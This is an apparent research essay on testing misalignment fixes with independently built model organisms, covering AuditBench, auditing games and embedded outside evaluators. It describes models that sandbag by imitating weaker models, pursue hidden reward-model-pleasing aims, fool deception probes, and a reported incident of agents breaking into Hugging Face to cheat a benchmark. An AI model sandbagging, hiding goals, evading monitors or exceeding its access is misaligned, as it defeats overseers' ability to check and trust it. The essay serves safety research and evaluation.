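Suppose a team has an upper bound of 5% on its fix's failure rate for the kinds of misalignment it sampled, but those kinds make up only 70% of the misaligned models the fix will be applied to. If the fix fails on all the others, its overall failure rate could be as high as 0.7 × 5% + 30%, or about 34%. Testing more organisms of the sampled kinds would reduce only the first term.

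### Leaving out one family at a time

Leave-one-family-out validation estimates how well a fix carries over to an unfamiliar kind of organism. The team divides its organisms into families, sets one aside, and develops the fix using only the others. It then tests the finished fix on the family it set aside. It repeats the process, including any tuning, until each family has been set aside once.

Dividing the organisms at random doesn't keep the tested behaviours out of development. If a team randomly chose 42 of AuditBench's models for development and kept 14 for testing, each test model would have a 99% chance of sharing its behaviour with at least one development model.

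The results of the consistency-training study can illustrate the idea, although its researchers didn't run this procedure. Suppose someone had seen the results for three of the behaviours and used them to predict the fourth:

| Behaviour left out | Runs with less misbehaviour, other three behaviours | Runs with less misbehaviour, behaviour left out |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 46% | 72% |
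| Reward hacking | 48% | 63% |
| Spurious correlations | 53% | 50% |
| Sycophancy | 61% | 25% |

*Calculated from the study's totals for all seven methods.*

Only the prediction for spurious correlations would have been close. The other three behaviours would have predicted the wrong direction for sycophancy. A team should therefore report the result for each family and look most closely at the worst, since an average would hide it.

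A team could also define the families by training recipe instead of behaviour, and leave out every organism made with one recipe. On AuditBench, this would have exposed the weakness of text completion on transcript-trained models.

Leaving a family out of the tuning doesn't fully prevent overfitting, because researchers who have already studied that family may still design the fix with it in mind. Automated agents have an advantage here because a team can restart them without access to the earlier results. Repeated rounds also leak information if the team redesigns its fix after seeing which families it failed on. With only four families, one unusual result can change the overall conclusion.

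### Which differences matter?

A varied set of organisms should differ in at least five ways: the behaviour, the recipe, the base model, the source of the training data and the people who built them. None of the three larger studies varies all five:

| | AuditBench | Consistency training | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviours | 14 | 4 | 2 |
| Recipes per behaviour | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Base models | 1 in the main results | 7 | 2 |
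| Data | Written by Claude models | One dataset per behaviour | One dataset per behaviour |
| Building team | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Organisms trained on different data or built by different teams may still not be independent. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compares three published organisms, including ones trained on medical and financial data. Training changed the activations of all three in almost the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random adapters. A fix that reverses this change could therefore succeed on all three for the same reason. A new team may also reuse an existing recipe. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) reuses AuditBench's documents and two-stage training for four behaviours, so its organisms could inherit flaws from both.

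Teams also need to vary the organisms' features independently. If every sycophantic organism uses one recipe and every reward hacker another, nobody can tell whether the behaviour or the recipe affected how well the fix worked. AuditBench avoids this by planting every behaviour with every recipe, but doing the same for five dimensions would take hundreds of models. A smaller design covers every pair of choices without covering every full combination. For example, three recipes, three base models and three teams have 27 possible combinations, but nine organisms are enough to pair every recipe once with each base model and each team, and every team once with each base model. With this design, researchers can't reliably detect effects that occur only with a particular combination.

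### Can a large number make up for shared assumptions?

A critic might say that adding organisms doesn't make a test more convincing if every builder pictures misalignment in the same way, because all the organisms would then be built on the same assumption.

A variation on the earlier calculation shows how much a shared flaw can limit confidence in a fix. Suppose again that 30 of 100 fixes generalise, and that these always pass. Each fix that doesn't generalise has a 10% chance of passing every test by exploiting a flaw shared by every organism in the suite. With enough organisms, the other bad fixes will each fail at least one test. That leaves the 30 good fixes and about seven bad ones, so a perfect record raises the team's confidence that a fix generalises to 30 out of 37, or 0.81. Adding more organisms with the same flaw can't raise it further. Reducing the 10% chance to 2% would raise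 the limit to 0.96.

The critic's objection therefore applies to successes more than to failures. One team built all of AuditBench and still found that its best tool was little use on a quarter of the models. The consistency-training researchers also built all their own organisms, and four behaviours were enough to refute the idea that the method is safe for alignment in general. A team can learn where its fix fails by varying its own organisms, but it needs organisms from people who make different assumptions to rule out a flaw that all its own organisms share.

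## Who else could supply the test models, and what would that cost?

A team that wants test models it did not design could get them from colleagues in the same lab, an outside institute, researchers who publish their own, or a competition. It could also use failures that arose by accident in ordinary training.

| Source of organisms | What becomes independent of the fix | What both sides may still share |
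|---|---|---|
| Separate team in the same laboratory | The planted behaviour and the recipe | Base models, tools, ideas about the threat, control over publication |
| Outside institute | Also the choice of organisms and the decision to publish | Published methods, and often co-authors |
| Open contributions | Recipes and data from many builders | Popular recipes, which designers can study before the test |
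| Competition to defeat current methods | The builders' incentive | Rules that define what counts as misbehaviour |
| Unplanned failures | The cause of the misbehaviour | The tests that people used to notice it |

### A separate team inside Anthropic

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes the auditing game with the model that secretly tries to please reward models. The red team built it by teaching a small Claude model about invented flaws in reward models, 52 in all, and training it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, which made the red team confident that it had learned a general aim rather than 47 separate habits.

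Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim or how the red team had trained it. After an open-ended investigation, each team learned of one odd habit and had to explain its cause and list what else the model did for the same reason. The three teams that had a sample of the training data succeeded, and they found the few documents in it that described the flaws. The fourth team had no training data and failed.

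That fits the obvious explanation, but four teams is a small sample. If one team was going to fail for an unrelated reason, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without data. The teams also had different levels of access to the model itself, so the missing data may not have been the only handicap.

The fastest success came from a white-box method. One researcher found the crucial documents in only 90 minutes by using sparse autoencoders to look for features that were active when the model read about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors". Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data for the same phrase worked equally well. The documents were there because the red team had given the model its aim by training it on text about that aim. The auditors didn't know this, but it still made their job easier. A model that developed such an aim naturally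 might have no such documents in its training data.

The autoencoders did better than searching the data on a harder version of the problem. When the researchers searched the data using one of the model's recipes for a chocolate-flavoured omelette, they found only more recipes, while the autoencoders revealed features related to flaws in reward models. Turning those features on and off showed that they caused the model to add chocolate.

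Both groups that ran the study worked at Anthropic, and one of them had developed the sparse autoencoders. The red team graded the auditors' reports. The auditors all knew that something was wrong with the model, so the auditing game could not measure false alarms. Separating the teams stopped the auditors from tuning their methods to the answer, and it was easy to arrange because nobody had to share a model outside the company. But an auditor who has learned the answer can't investigate the same test model blind again, so a company that relies on its own staff will eventually need new test models or new auditors.

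### A red team that tried to win

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran a similar game with models that underperform on purpose, or "sandbag", and included harmless models to catch false alarms. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team of three or four people trained five models per game. A blue team of the same size had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

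In a practice game, the red team made only a token effort. The blue team read the models' answers and varied the prompts, which mostly worked, although it missed one sandbagger. For the final game, the red team trained its two sandbaggers to imitate the answers of a weaker model, so that their mistakes looked like honest ones. It also gave some models harmless oddities, such as switching languages or using too many double negatives.

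After 160 person-hours, the blue team had classified only one of the five models correctly. It had missed a sandbagger and accused all three harmless models of sandbagging. Probes for deception had correctly flagged one sandbagger, but the oddities also triggered them, and the blue team didn't know which results to trust. It then received another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and classified two of the five correctly.

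Training was much better at repairing sandbaggers than at detecting them. A single correct demonstration of a test question restored every sandbagger's full performance. But training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues warn that their sandbaggers may have been unusually easy to repair because they were password-locked, which is also what the Llama replication found.

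There are too few scores to estimate how often auditors would fail. Tossing a coin for each model would get one or none right about 19% of the time. All the sandbaggers came from one Llama model, and there was only one blue team. The contrast between the two games is more useful. The same project produced both sets of organisms, but methods that had mostly worked on the first set failed on the second, when the builders were trying to defeat them.

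This test was also only partly external. The researchers came from Anthropic, AISI and the safety organisation FAR.AI, and one of them, Samuel Marks, had led the paper on Anthropic's auditing game.

### Open contributions and prizes

Researchers already borrow one another's test models, and AISI has published the ones from its games. Borrowing has exposed faults that the builders might have missed, as with the three fragile sleeper agents in the Llama replication and the damaged models that Wang and colleagues re-examined.

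However, contributors tend to use cheap and familiar recipes, so twenty public organisms may all be LoRA adapters on versions of Llama. Public organisms also become less useful as tests over time, because designers can tune their methods on them and a language model used as the investigator may have been trained on the paper that gives the answer. A model trained on descriptions of the auditing game, for example, might identify the hidden aim from a single clue, such as chocolate in an omelette. Contributors could avoid this by giving their organisms to a neutral organisation that uses them for one round of tests and then publishes them.

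A competition can give builders a reason to look for weaknesses that a method's own designers would rather not find. The evasive track of the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge gave entrants that reason to look for weaknesses in trojan detectors. But once other entrants had examples of one leading attack, two teams detected it perfectly, so an adversarial test model may be most useful before anyone has seen others like it.

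A prize for defeating current methods also rewards test models that are unlike any misaligned model people expect to see. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that their sandbaggers are more like models a malicious developer would train than models that learn to sandbag by themselves, and may be harder to detect than the latter. Ordinary models don't overuse double negatives, so the number of false alarms in the game is a poor guide to how many an audit would normally raise.

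Entry rules can exclude some unfair organisms. AISI's sandbaggers had to score at least ten percentage points higher on some test when given the password, which proved they had a hidden ability to find. The harmless models could score no more than five points lower on any test than the model they came from. These rules made the game winnable in principle, but they didn't make the organisms realistic. A competition could go further by accepting only organisms that a developer might plausibly have trained by mistake, like the integrated organisms that Szablewski and colleagues made by slanting a few of OLMo's preference pairs.

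### How protein researchers get their test cases

CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), a contest held every two years since 1994, gets its test cases from people who aren't designing them for the contest. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes. Working out a protein's shape by experiment can take months or years, so researchers would like to predict it from its amino acid sequence.

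CASP's organisers ask experimental laboratories for proteins whose shapes they have recently solved or expect to solve soon, but have not made public. Predictors receive the sequences and submit predicted shapes, which independent assessors compare with the experimental results. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 achieved a median score of about 92 out of 100. The score was convincing because DeepMind could not have fitted its method to shapes it had never seen.

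The experimentalists usually study a protein because it matters to a disease or some other biological question, so they have no reason to choose proteins that are easy or hard for a particular prediction method. New targets also replace the old ones in every round, so ageing is much less of a problem. The targets aren't a random sample, because some proteins are much harder to study by experiment than others, but the people whose methods are being tested don't introduce that bias.

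Misalignment research has no equivalent source, partly because nobody has an experiment that reveals a model's aims the way crystallography reveals a protein's shape, independently of any prediction. The people who build a test model know its aims only because they planted them.

Another reason is that people who come across natural failures have little incentive to share them. Companies do produce such failures by accident. In the summer of 2026, agents run by OpenAI, the company that develops ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, they were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has since sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general called this one of 80 incidents that showed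 a "loss of control". If OpenAI still has the models involved, it may have valuable test cases, but the lawsuit gives it a strong reason not to share them.

A company that wanted to contribute would need to save a copy of the model from before the repair, along with the tasks that provoked the failure. Other teams could then test their fixes and detectors on it. Chen and colleagues did something similar with existing failures of small public models. This could work for visible misbehaviour such as reward hacking or unauthorised attacks, because a transcript can show what the model did, but it could not provide a scheming model that nobody has caught.

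### What the companies have promised outside evaluators

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies should improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His first step was to give "embedded" evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check that a company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its models and training processes (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). Sam Altman replied that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

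As reported, both commitments have evaluators inspect what the companies have built. Neither includes supplying model organisms or testing the companies' methods on them.

Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun to receive employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. They cannot access model architecture, customer data or legally privileged information. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio has narrower access and needs approval to publish.

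**OpenAI** announced four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

| Assessor | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| Goodfire | Models' internals during training |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and the monitoring of its models |
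| Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests |

Critics think these arrangements fall short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that the assessors have narrow assignments, that only two of the groups seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce confirms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its six-week access, starting in early December, is not comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but agrees that the programme doesn't meet the pledge.

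Some of the planned work could still produce better test models. METR will be able to sample saved versions of the model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run and look for misbehaviour that the company's tests and monitors missed. Any version that misbehaves in this way would be worth keeping as a test case, because the failure arose naturally and existing methods are known to overlook it. OpenAI's description of the assessment covers finding these failures but does not include a plan to reuse them.

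Evaluators could also bring their own test models. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a company's safety claims. If a company claims that its monitor would catch a model sabotaging its work, an evaluator could train a model to sabotage its work, without telling the monitor's designers how, and see whether the monitor catches it. Apollo has some experience with in-house fixes. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work with OpenAI that stress-tested the company's anti-scheming training.

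### What independent organisms would cost

Outside builders need more access than companies usually give. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that no external tester of OpenAI's GPT-5 had more than three weeks of continuous access before release. The testers with the most access could send prompts to versions without safety filters or training against harmful answers. Sending prompts helps testers find bad behaviour, but it doesn't let them plant a behaviour in a model or examine its activations.

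An outside team can build the test model from a public model, but it won't know whether the result applies to the company's own model. Alternatively, it could write the training data and have a separate group inside the company train the test model. The company would keep its weights private, and the people who designed the fix would not learn how the test model was trained.

Publishing a model that gives false baking advice does little harm, but publishing a capable model trained to sabotage its developers could be dangerous. TrojAI's evaluators had each team submit a detector as a program, so they didn't have to send out their hidden models. A safety institute could do the same with misaligned test models, though companies may be as reluctant to hand over their fixes as their models.

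Keeping everything secret makes the results hard to check. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Transluce can't publish results on models that exist only inside the company, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. Similarly, if the test organisms were secret, readers would learn that a fix had passed but couldn't check whether it passed because of an artifact of how the organisms were built. Publishing the organisms after each round, as CASP does with its structures, would let other researchers look for such artifacts, at least where the models are safe to release.

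The blue team's time limits in the sandbagging games add up to 280 person-hours, or seven weeks of full-time work for one person. That covers reaching a verdict on ten models, but not building them or preparing the methods. Automated investigators would be cheaper, but AuditBench's results show that a tool's value can depend on the person or model using it.

Somebody also has to pay the outsiders without influencing their results. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly for its work as an embedded evaluator. The two companies also run a business group together, and a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and office space, but a nonprofit can do this only if somebody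 else funds it. For suppliers of test models, how they are paid matters as well as who pays them. A supplier who earns a bonus whenever a fix fails has a reason to build test models that are impossible to fix. A fixed fee agreed before the test would remove that incentive, but a supplier who depends on the company for the next contract would still have a reason to build easy ones.

### Do outside teams share the same assumptions anyway?

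Outside builders might make little difference, because they read the same papers and use the same recipes as the teams developing the fixes, and some used to work with those teams. If they all misunderstand misalignment in the same way, a fix could pass tests from ten institutions and still fail on a naturally misaligned model.

The objection is right about shared assumptions, but they are only one source of circularity. Another is a team's habits in building models, which can differ even between groups that agree completely about the threat. Edraki and colleagues' comparison of trojan detectors gives a rough idea of how much these differences matter.

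Odyssey's detector and ULP averaged 98% accuracy on models from their own developers and 72.5% on models from the other team, a difference of about 25 percentage points. The comparison controls for one detector being better overall, or one set of models being easier, because each detector and each set of models counts once in both averages. Uneven tuning may explain part of the gap. Even so, both groups were working on the same problem with access to the same literature, and testing each detector only on its own team's models would have hidden most of its errors.

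Safety teams could measure this home advantage for model organisms. If four groups each supplied a fix and several organisms, an evaluator could test every fix on every organism and compare how each fix does on its own group's organisms and on the others'. A large gap would be evidence of circularity. A small gap would suggest that construction artifacts and tuning aren't inflating the results much, though the results could still depend on assumptions that all four groups share.

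A team with different incentives can also help, even if it knows the same research. AISI's red team worked on the same project as the blue team and knew the same research, but because it was now trying to win, it found weaknesses that had not mattered in the practice game. More teams can also try more ideas. After Anthropic and OpenAI ran safety tests on each other's models in 2025, VentureBeat quoted Anthropic's view that no single team could explore every useful way of testing a model.

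No arrangement of teams guarantees that somebody will think of the right failure to test for, so companies should preserve the models behind unplanned incidents, even when the misbehaviour looks crude compared with the scheming that researchers fear.
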